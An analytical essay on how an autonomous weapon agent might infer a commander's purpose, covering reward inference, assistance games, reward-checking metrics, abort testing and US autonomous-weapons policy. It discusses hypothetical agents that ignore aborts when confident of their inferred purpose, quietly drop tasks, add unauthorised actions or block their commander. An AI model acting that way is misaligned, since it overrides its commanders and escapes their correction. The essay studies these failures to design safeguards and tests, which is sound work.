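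In practice, no developer would put the reversed commander on the agent's list, but leaving it off is an assumption about people that more data on behaviour can't confirm. More plausible ambiguities also remain. Suppose a commander with purpose D prefers the intact bridge to a needless demolition 88 percent of the time. That rate fits a demolition that loses 0.4 points with β at 5, or one that loses 2 points with β at 1. If leaving the bridge up still loses one point under B, the agent should spare it when the probability of D is above 0.71 in the first case and above 0.33 in the second. If B and D are equally likely, the agent would destroy the bridge in the first case and spare it in the second, even though the commander's answers are the same in both. A developer could estimate β from other questions whose stakes are already known, but would have to assume that the commander is equally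 reliable on both sets of questions.

### A slightly wrong model of the commander

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine what happens when the model of the person is nearly right. They work out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold. The models include the choice formula and the assumption that people always act optimally. They conclude that a very mild departure can produce a very large error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they write that the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications. The sensitivity results are mathematical, so they show that large errors are possible but not how often an agent would make them with real commanders.

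A small error in the agent's model of the commander can also cause a growing error in the inferred purpose as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent expects a commander to ask for an update on 50 percent of missions under D and 40 percent under B. This commander always has purpose D but is busy and asks on only 40 percent, so the agent's estimate for D is ten percentage points too high. Each question multiplies the odds of B by 0.4/0.5, and each mission without a question multiplies them by 0.6/0.5. Starting from even odds, the agent's probability for B is 0.88 after 40 questions in 100 missions, and 0.98 after 200 missions at the same rate. With a correct model, the agent would have learned nothing about the purpose, because this commander would ask just as often under B. By the calculation in the last section, an agent this confident prefers to ignore aborts unless it expects the commander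 to err less than 1 percent of the time.

The agent may also be wrong about what else the commander could have done, an error that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021. Suppose it believes the commander could have posted troops at the crossing instead. Posting troops would be worth as much as destroying the bridge under D, but nothing under B. With β at 5, the order to destroy the bridge then has a probability of 0.5 under D and 0.993 under B, and the posterior for B rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But if the commander had no troops to spare, the order carries no information about the purpose. A verdict similarly misleads an agent that doesn't know how much of the replay the commander saw.

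### Purposes that are missing, change or conflict

The probabilities in a posterior always add up to 1, even if every purpose on the list is wrong. Suppose the commander wants the bridge so friendly forces can cross it, but the agent considers only D and B. The commander asks engineers how much weight the bridge can carry. If this question has a 2 percent chance under both D and B, the posterior doesn't change.

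The only warning is the denominator in Bayes' rule, the total probability of the evidence, which is 0.02. A developer could have the agent stop and ask when that figure is unusually low. This would catch the question about the bridge's weight, but only if the agent's model distinguishes it from ordinary radio traffic. Carey's objection to similar checks applies here too, since an agent that can't distinguish two actions won't notice anything odd.

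Evidence can also go out of date. Suppose the agent correctly gives B a probability of 0.98 after many missions, and then the commander's purpose changes to D. The commander is still four times as likely to ask where the column is under D as under B, but the agent would need four such questions before it spared the bridge. If it allowed a 20 percent chance that the purpose had changed since it collected the old evidence, it would need only two. But it would also give less weight to old evidence that was still good.

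A conflict between commanders is harder to handle with probabilities. Their intents are supposed to fit together, but a plan can change at one level of command before another hears of it. The battalion commander might want the column stopped while the brigade commander now wants the bridge intact. Both purposes are real, so it would be a mistake to average them as if the agent were unsure which one was. Someone with the authority to choose between them has to decide.

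An officer who noticed the conflict would call the battalion commander. But an agent might decide that brigade's purpose matters more and quietly drop the task, which would take the decision away from the person who gave the order. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. This seems to require the agent to report such a conflict and wait for a decision.

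### Acting beyond the order

An order is evidence of what the commander wants, but it also gives permission to act. The methods in earlier sections treat it only as evidence. If the column turns away from the bridge and heads for a ford upstream, purpose D gives the agent a reason to block the ford as well. Even if the commander would want this, nobody has authorised the agent to act there. The commander may also have left the ford out of the order for a reason the agent doesn't know, such as the people who live beside it.

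This danger arises only when the agent infers a purpose, since the bare order "destroy the bridge" gives it no reason to go near the ford. The danger grows with the level of command whose purpose the agent infers. The battalion commander's purpose of stopping one column might justify a few other actions, while the division's purpose could justify hundreds.

An agent that can consider many actions will probably find one that its inferred purpose seems to justify. Suppose none of the actions it could take without orders is a good idea, but it wrongly approves each with a probability of 5 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 64 percent with 20 such actions and more than 99 percent with 100. If the agent decides only whether to drop its assigned task, the same error rate means it wrongly drops a useful task 5 percent of the time.

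Under disciplined initiative, US officers may go beyond the task when doing so serves the intent. There is a serious case for allowing agents to do the same, because an agent that kept strictly to its task at the bridge would have to leave the ford open whenever the radio failed, and a column that crossed there would still defeat the purpose. But a commander can question an officer before trusting them with this freedom. It would be hard to establish the same trust in an agent that infers the purpose using an observation model that may be slightly wrong.

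A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use an inferred purpose to question or drop an action, but not to add one. It could suggest blocking the ford, but would need a new order to do it. This rule still carries some risk, because an agent that wrongly spares the bridge may let the column across. The agent should therefore ask before dropping an action whenever it can.

### Intent in Directive 3000.09

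The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers the development and use of real weapon systems, so it may not apply to a research agent that exists only in a simulator, but anyone who wanted to field a version of that agent would have to comply.

The directive requires a weapon system to complete an engagement within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", along with other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing, so the operator's silence doesn't count as permission. In Army doctrine, the commander's intent can justify an officer's departure from the plan, but under the directive it limits what the weapon may do.

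The Department of Defense doesn't explain how the system should learn what the commander and operator intend, or what it should do if their intentions differ. An operator could enter the area and the deadline before launch, or the agent could infer them. Entered limits are much easier to verify, and senior officials have to verify that an autonomous weapon's design meets this requirement before formal development. A system also needs a new review if its algorithms or intended missions change substantially from those already approved. An agent that kept extending its missions to suit an inferred purpose could end up carrying out missions the reviewers hadn't examined.

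The directive is also meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. Blocking the ford with force could fit this definition, depending on what the agent hit. The needless demolition fits it less well, because the commander named the bridge as the target. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage that goes beyond the commander's intent, so the demolition might count if it cut off the local population. If it doesn't count, a developer could meet the requirement with an agent that destroys bridges needlessly.

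An agent can't satisfy the policy by doing nothing. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and explicitly says it does not mean never engaging targets. Lavaland's scoring had no comparable requirement to meet objectives.

The 2023 text still seems to be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists January 2023 as the latest update. In June 2026, the president gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new version and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, an article in Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* warns that the update could radically change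 the US approach, so the requirement to stop or ask may be changed or removed.

### Which parts of an order to take literally

Area and time limits are the easiest parts of an order to make binding, because software can compare a position with a boundary, or the time with a deadline, without knowing why the commander chose them. A time limit can also replace some inference about purpose. If the order to destroy the bridge expires at dawn, the agent won't carry it out the next afternoon, when purpose D no longer applies. But if the column turns back at midnight, the time limit won't stop the agent from destroying the bridge before dawn.

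An agent should keep to the limits in its order unless the commander changes them, because it may not know why they were set. The commander sets them before knowing what will happen, so an agent might reach the bridge a minute after the deadline with the column still approaching. A commander with purpose D would probably want it to go ahead, but the deadline might exist because a friendly unit is due to cross at that time, and the agent can't tell from the deadline alone. If the link is working, the agent can ask for an extension, which takes the commander only a few seconds to give. With no link, it should still keep to the limit, because a commander who wants some flexibility can write it into the order.

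Rules of engagement, which specify when and how a force may use weapons, are more difficult to turn into hard limits. Some are plain prohibitions that software can check, but others depend on judgements, such as whether someone shows hostile intent, which an agent can only make by interpreting what it sees. A hard limit can still stop the agent from using the mission's purpose as a reason to relax a rule. An agent that is unsure whether a rule allows an action should treat the action as forbidden and ask, however much it would help the mission.

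People can still understand the same word differently, as Shattuck's officers did with "delay". Developers can't avoid this problem by telling the agent to be literal, because somebody has to decide what the literal meaning is. The commander and the developers would have to agree on that meaning beforehand and test the agent on borderline cases.

An abort order is still the strongest candidate for literal obedience, although the current Department of Defense directive supports this less directly than one might expect. The department requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate system functions, and its ethical principles require the ability to disengage systems that show unintended behaviour. But it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Only the narrower definition of an "operator-supervised" system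 includes the ability to intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would make this more explicit. It would require methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill, so these provisions were not yet law.

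The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises its 2021 position, which calls for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that select and apply force to human targets. One of its reasons is that it is hard to anticipate and limit what such weapons will do. Inferring a purpose could make this harder, since the same order could lead to different actions depending on the evidence an agent had collected. But an agent that uses inference only to call off a needless demolition would do less harm than one that follows the order literally.

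Poor inference is a good reason to make the agent ask more often, but a weak reason to have it carry out a task that has obviously become pointless. Some people would let the agent infer nothing, because they think systems can't yet interpret intent accurately. The evidence for this is fairly good but dated, because the model trained on Risk strategies was far smaller than current language models, which might do much better. Shattuck's officers often missed the intent too, so people also have this difficulty. An agent that takes orders literally still acts on an assumption about their purpose. If it always destroys the bridge, it behaves as if it were certain of B.

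### Deciding in advance

Commanders can leave less to inference if they decide more beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on medical directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The people responsible for an autonomous system would set out, with expert advice and without the time pressure of battle, what it may do in future situations.

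They would prepare by working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, so that they have a chance to see what they are authorising. Devitt suggests slowing the simulation down when the system acts too fast for people to follow, and speeding it up when the system may do nothing important for days. For a swarm, people would study the results of many simulated runs before setting its limits.

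In the bridge example, the commander could watch the column turn back in a simulation and record that the agent should spare the bridge in that case. The commander could also specify what the agent should do if it loses contact, and whether it may ever act at the ford. The first instruction would settle the case in which D and B differ, so the agent wouldn't need to infer the purpose there. Ratner and colleagues similarly asked people to write a separate reward for each scenario, but here the commander writes an instruction the agent must follow.

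Such a directive covers only the situations somebody thought of, just as a patient's advance directive may not cover an illness that takes an unexpected course. The commander's purpose could also change after the directive is signed, so the directive would need an expiry date and a quick way to cancel it.

Devitt offers a method for developing these agreements but doesn't specify which legal requirements, prohibitions and operational limits they should contain, so the proposal doesn't settle which actions a commander may approve in advance. A commander could misuse a directive by approving "whatever is needed to stop the column", which would give the agent back the freedom that the directive was supposed to limit.

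### Who answers for an action nobody ordered?

US policy makes people responsible for the use of these weapons. The Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate them to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If an agent blocks the ford because of what it inferred, its commander can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent made the decision.

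The same official claimed that Directive 3000.09 states that a human operator has always been in the loop. The text doesn't support this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that choose targets after activation without further human input. A person may therefore be responsible for a particular action without having approved it or known it was about to happen.

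That makes it harder to say who is to blame. According to Devitt, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, had the knowledge and ability to make it, and could reasonably foresee its consequences. Legal responsibility requires that a human directs the system's activities and is accountable for its behaviour. A commander who knew that the agent extended orders to fit their purpose, and had seen it do so in training, could probably have foreseen the action at the ford. A commander who believed it only carried out named tasks could not have, and much of the blame would shift to whoever built it or approved it for use without explaining how it worked.

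Developers also make some of these decisions without giving an order. With the numbers in the bridge example, an agent that is 70 percent sure of purpose D still destroys the bridge after the column has gone, because a developer set the loss from a needless demolition at 0.4. Setting that number is a judgement about when to use force, so the commander should at least know the number and be able to change it.

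Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability. The 2026 memorandum does little to address the accountability concerns. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but according to Mondaq, that part of the memorandum deals with censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

The issue could become more pressing if agents start to act without waiting for an order. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised US targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so the doctrine describes a possible future rather than current practice. If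 an agent does initiate an action, there may be no named task to compare it with, and the inferred purpose would be its only justification.

The rule that agents may not add actions would avoid most of these cases, because a person would have specified everything the agent did, either in the order or beforehand. The agent could still wrongly drop a task. To judge those cases, investigators would need to know which purposes the agent considered, the probability it assigned to each, and what evidence changed those probabilities. The Senate draft would require records of target selection data and logic, but those records might not include any of this when the agent decided not to act.

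Somebody also has to review the records. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon office that helps teach staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

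The Senate draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A needless demolition might never appear in it, because reviewers would recognise the mistake only if somebody had recorded why the commander wanted the bridge destroyed.

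## Which techniques yield a signal that an agent can be trained on?

None of the techniques in the earlier sections provides a complete training signal for a weapon agent on its own. Most produce probabilities over purposes, while reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each simulated run. How a developer converts the probabilities into a reward strongly affects what the agent learns. The most promising method is to draw one of the possible purposes for each run, hide it from the agent, and reward the agent for serving it. Researchers have trained a building assistant this way in Minecraft, but none of the wargame studies used this method.

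### What the signal has to do

A usable signal must score a run. To turn a probability of 0.8 for purpose D (stop this column) into a score, someone must first assign a value to each outcome under D. If the score arrives only at the end of the run, the agent has little to learn from along the way. Bonuses for progress can help, but a bonus for carrying out the order can also lead to a needless demolition.

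Potential-based shaping is a safer kind of bonus. The developer gives each situation a "potential", and the agent gains points when the potential rises and loses them when it falls. If the potential always returns to zero at the end, the agent loses whatever points it gained for progress, so a needless demolition is still worth 0.6 under D and sparing the bridge is still worth 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in this way or by a positive scale factor, because they always have the same best policies.

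The signal must also differ from task completion when the task and the purpose separate, which rules out the "bridge down" proxy.

The signal must also track uncertainty about an order's purpose, so that the agent benefits from asking for clarification. It must change when a new order or an abort arrives. If a demolition still earns a reward after the commander has called it off, the agent has an incentive to carry it out anyway.

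Finally, the signal must not require more human judgement than people can supply. The OpSim agent fought 212,000 simulated battles. A commander who spent one minute judging each would need about 440 eight-hour days, so people can judge only a sample and software has to score the rest.

### Averaging over the purposes

The simplest way to train on a posterior is to multiply an action's score under each purpose by that purpose's probability and add the results. If the column is gone and purposes D and B (have the bridge down regardless) are equally likely, destroying the bridge scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0.5, as before, so the agent learns to destroy it.

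Planning for the average of the inferred rewards is reasonable for an agent that has to decide without help. But in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning for a single reward equal to that average. The agent's uncertainty about which reward is correct then has no further effect on its plan.

In particular, the agent loses its reason to ask. Suppose a question has a penalty of 0.1. Under the averaged reward, a demolition scores 0.8 whatever the commander replies, so asking first and then destroying the bridge scores 0.7, and the agent will learn never to ask. A developer could recalculate the average after each message and give the agent the new probabilities. The agent would then spare the bridge if it heard that the purpose was D, but it would still have no reason to seek that information if it treated its current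 average as final.

### Preparing for the worst purpose

The Lavaland robots planned for the worst plausible reward instead. With the raw scores in the bridge example, this is no more cautious than averaging. The agent destroys the bridge because doing so scores at least 0.6 under either purpose, while leaving it could score 0.

If the agent instead measures each outcome against leaving the bridge alone, it holds back. Destroying the bridge is then worth −0.4 under D and +1 under B, so its worst case is −0.4, while leaving it is worth 0 under both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they examine three. The table applies each to the bridge after the column has gone.

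| Reference point | Worst case if the agent destroys the bridge | Worst case if it leaves it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | Destroy |
| The starting situation, with the bridge standing | −0.4 | 0 | Leave |
| What the agent achieved in training, where the column always came | −0.4 | −1 | Destroy |
| All the runs the agent could choose from | −0.91 | −1.31 | Destroy |

None of these choices depends on how probable D is. The starting situation is the natural reference for an action nobody can undo, because with that reference the agent acts only if acting is better under every purpose on its list. It would still destroy the bridge while the column was coming, since that serves both purposes.

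However, adding one unlikely purpose can make the agent disobey a plain order. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of purpose K (keep the bridge), under which destroying the bridge is worth −1. The worst case for destroying it is now −1 even while the column is coming, so the agent disobeys the order.

Ordinary training uses a reward for each step, but the worst case for a whole run can't be split up that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at every step. This is more pessimistic, because the agent may plan for purpose D at one step and purpose B at the next, although no commander has both.

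Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a compromise that works with standard training algorithms:

score = λ × average over all purposes + (1 − λ) × average over the worst cases

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and what share of the probability counts as the worst cases, for example the worst tenth. If the column is gone, the odds are even, and scores are measured relative to leaving the bridge, destroying it scores 0.3λ − 0.4(1 − λ). The agent therefore spares the bridge if λ is below about 0.57. While the column is coming, the 1 percent chance of K no longer stops the agent from acting, because K makes up only a tenth of the worst tenth. The average over that tenth is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent follows the order.

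During training, the method scores each run under every purpose on the list, then gives more weight to the purposes the current policy serves badly. This takes extra computation but no extra simulated runs. The posterior can come from inverse reward design, demonstrations or comparisons. Javed and colleagues report that when demonstrations were ambiguous, the method performed better than other ways of learning from them.

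The resulting agent hedges well but earns no reward for asking questions. Training scores each run under every purpose at once, so a simulated commander can't give an answer that is true under purpose D and false under B.

### Hiding the purpose from the agent

In an assistance game, a person and an agent act in the same world and share a reward that only the person knows. To train the agent, the simulator draws a purpose at the start of each run, gives it to a simulated commander, and scores the run against that purpose. The agent sees only what the commander does and says.

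When the odds are even and the column is gone, destroying the bridge without asking still averages 0.8 over many runs, but asking first now earns 0.9 after the penalty, so the agent learns to ask. If more evidence is likely to arrive soon, it can learn to wait in the same way.

This moves the assumptions behind the inference into the simulator. The share of runs with purpose D acts as the prior for D, and the simulated commander's behaviour acts as the observation model. If the simulated commander always explains orders but the real one seldom does, the agent will misread silence as badly as an agent that applied Bayes' rule with the wrong probabilities.

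Until recently, researchers had tried this only in games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this version of Minecraft, set in a world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, a person builds a house from a plan and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and loses a point for each mistake.

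Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden, the basic version built none of the house and the best modified version built 7 percent. They think the reward was too noisy for the assistant to learn to guess the plan and act on its guess at the same time. Most of its early actions were mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. A weapon agent could fail in the same way, and its developers might mistake its inaction for restraint.

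In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a separate search uses these predictions to compare possible moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The researchers ran 1,000 test games with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training set. The assistant built 27 percent of the house. With its help, the simulated person took 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone, and the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 percent.

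The quality of the assistant depended heavily on which simulated person it was trained with. The researchers compared eight versions of this person, some of which imitated 18 recorded games played by five people. The best assistants generally came from versions that combined imitation with planning. The worst came from two versions that only pursued the reward, one of which approximated the choice formula used by most of the methods in earlier sections. This is a reason not to train a weapon agent with a simulated commander based only on that formula.

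Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones, which suggests that it used corrections as evidence about the whole plan.

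This experiment is the best evidence that an agent can learn to serve a goal it can't see when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is weaker evidence about commanders, because participants could see the plan on the screen and every block was either right or wrong. A commander may find it hard to specify even the end state they want. The assistant could only move, place blocks and remove them, so the experiment didn't test whether it would ask a question or obey an order to abort.

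In one of the PPO versions, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. A weapon agent rewarded only for its own demolitions would have a similar incentive to prevent its commander from acting.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline a version for chat assistants that would suit military orders better. The goals would come from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a weapon agent, scenario writers could write the purposes, and a language model could turn each one into an order. The simulator could then score most of the end state without a second model. The researchers have not built the chat version, and a language model might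 explain its orders far more often than a busy officer would.

The theory is also unfinished. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms work in experiments but haven't been proven to play these games optimally. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. An agent and its simulated commander could therefore learn habits that work between them but that no real commander shares.

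### How the techniques compare

The table shows how far each technique meets the five requirements. The last column refers to the wargame studies described earlier.

| Technique | Scores a run | Separates task from purpose | Keeps track of doubt | Responds to a new order or abort | Human judgement needed | Tried in a military simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Yes, under each possible objective | Only if the designer considered scenarios where they differ | Yes | No, unless someone writes a new reward | One reward, or one for each scenario | No |
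| Inference from language | Only after someone writes a score for each purpose | If commanders give reasons | Yes, unless a model writes a single reward | Yes | Little for each order, but checking it takes past orders with known purposes | Partly: researchers inferred goals in Risk but trained no agent on them |
| Comparisons of runs | Yes | If the runs differ in the right way and the judge sees why | Usually not | Not without new comparisons | From a handful to thousands of verdicts | No |
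| Language and comparisons in one posterior | Yes, once each purpose has a score | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes, until the developer averages it | Yes | An order and a few well-chosen comparisons | No |
| Assistance game using that posterior | Yes, under the hidden purpose | Yes, if the scenarios do | Yes, through what the agent learns to do | Yes, if the simulated commander sends them | The same, plus recordings of real commanders | No |

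The techniques complement each other fairly well. An order takes little effort to give and arrives when it is needed, but an agent can seldom infer from it how bad a needless demolition would be. It can learn that from comparisons, though these take up a commander's time. Inverse reward design is most useful for the score, because a developer will still have to write one and it will still have gaps.

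The full combination in the last row looks best in theory, partly because nobody has tried it. It requires everything the other rows do, plus a believable simulated commander, and a mistake in any part could spoil the result. It makes sense only when commanders can't pick the purpose from a list.

### Checking the reward before training

The usual way to check a reward is to train an agent on it and see how the agent behaves. Gleave and colleagues explain that this can make a good reward look bad because the training failed, or a bad one look good because the test was too easy. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

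EPIC compares two rewards without training anything. It removes any potential-based shaping, then measures how closely the two rewards correlate over a chosen set of steps. The resulting distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned in a simple maze, then moved the wall and trained new agents on those rewards. Two rewards with a small EPIC distance from the true reward led to about the same performance in the new maze as the true reward did. Two others, roughly ten times as far from the true reward, led to much worse performance.

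The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on which steps are compared. One constructed reward, called Mirage, matched the true reward except near a spot that agents rarely visited, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. The distance between the two was 0.00005 when measured on steps from an expert's runs, but 0.397 on a mix of expert and random behaviour.

The bridge example shows the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues use a simpler measure as a baseline, which compares two reward functions by correlating their total rewards over whole runs. If the column comes in every run, the "bridge down" proxy and purpose D correlate perfectly, so the distance between them is 0. The distance is 0.56 when the comparison includes all four combinations of what the column does and what the agent does.

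Later papers raise other doubts about EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the most that could be lost.

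A more basic difficulty is that EPIC needs a true reward to compare with, and a commander can't supply one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of runs instead. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs of runs that the reward and the person rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

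Suppose a commander with purpose D ranks the four bridge runs. The "bridge down" proxy orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, ties two pairs that the commander ranks, and ranks one pair that the commander ties, for a score of 0.22. The "no crossing" proxy orders three pairs correctly and none incorrectly, and ties two pairs that the commander ranks, for a score of 0.77. It scores below 1 because it treats a needless demolition and a spared bridge as equally good. If the commander ranked only runs in which the column came, both proxies would score 1.

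The ranking can be short. In the small grid world that Muslimani and colleagues used, scores from 12 runs correlated closely with scores from 1,200. In the same study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, and they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a person ranks inconsistently. A brigade operation would also probably need more than 12 runs.

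In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, choosing eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by judging 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups were tiny and the results varied a lot within each, but the difference was statistically significant.

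The same paper also turns the coefficient into a training objective for learned rewards. A developer who does this has to keep some of the commander's rankings out of training. Otherwise, a high score shows only that the reward fits the rankings it was trained on.

### Testing the agent

An agent trained on a correct reward can still pursue the wrong purpose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen when scenarios that distinguish a proxy from the true goal are too rare in training. Suppose the reward is right for purpose D, but the column turns back in only 1 percent of runs. An agent that always destroys the bridge loses 0.4 points in each of those runs, or an average of 0.004 points across all runs, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

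One method searches for the scenarios in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and trains the agent on those. In grid-world experiments, agents trained this way were more likely to learn the intended goal than agents trained on random scenarios, though the method didn't always work. It assumes that the reward is reliable in rare scenarios, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have thought about.

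A test for weapon agents should therefore consist mostly of such scenarios, with enough ordinary ones to detect an agent that has only learned to leave bridges alone.

| What happens after the order | Right response under D | Right response under B | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The column keeps coming | Destroy the bridge | Destroy the bridge | The agent has learned to spare every bridge |
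| The column turns back, and the order gave the purpose | Leave it | Destroy it | The agent ignores the stated purpose |
| The column turns back, and the order didn't give the purpose | Ask | Ask | The agent guesses |
| The commander aborts while the column is coming | Stop | Stop | The agent trusts its own reading over the abort |
| The commander aborts, then the column returns | Stay stopped and report | Stay stopped and report | The agent treats the abort as out of date |

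Some of the orders should be new to the agent. Replacing "build" with "construct", as in the StarCraft II study, tests little beyond vocabulary. Holding out all the orders from some commanders would reveal more, since people differ in how often they explain themselves. The hardest test would hold out a whole purpose, such as K. An agent that has never trained on K can't be expected to infer it, but it should notice that the commander's messages fit none of the purposes it knows, and then ask.

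Aborts should arrive at different times, such as soon after the order, halfway through and just before the agent does something irreversible. The last is the hardest test, because the agent has almost earned its reward. Each run with an abort needs a matching run without one, so that evaluators can see whether the agent hurries or drops its link when it expects a recall. The test needs many runs, but each takes few resources. If an agent obeys all of 30 aborts, it could still refuse about 10 percent of the time. If it obeys all of 300, the plausible upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

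The scenario's author should write down the purpose, and what each outcome is worth under it, before anyone sees the agent act. The judges should know that purpose and watch a replay that includes the column, but they shouldn't know which agent they are watching. At least two of them should judge each run separately, so that their disagreement shows how much of the score is opinion. As with a commander's feedback, they should judge each decision before learning how it turned out.

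The scores also need baselines, and two useful ones are an agent that takes orders literally and an agent that knows the purpose from the start. With the column gone and D and B equally likely, the literal agent averages 0.8 and the informed agent averages 1. An agent that asks, at a penalty of 0.1, scores 0.9, closing half the gap. Evaluators should average over both purposes, because a test that used only D would favour an agent that never destroys a bridge once the column has gone.

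Officers could take the same test as the agent. Shattuck's results can't replace that test, because his company commanders worked from different orders and had no simulator to act in. A fair comparison would give officers and the agent the same orders, information and chance to call the commander.
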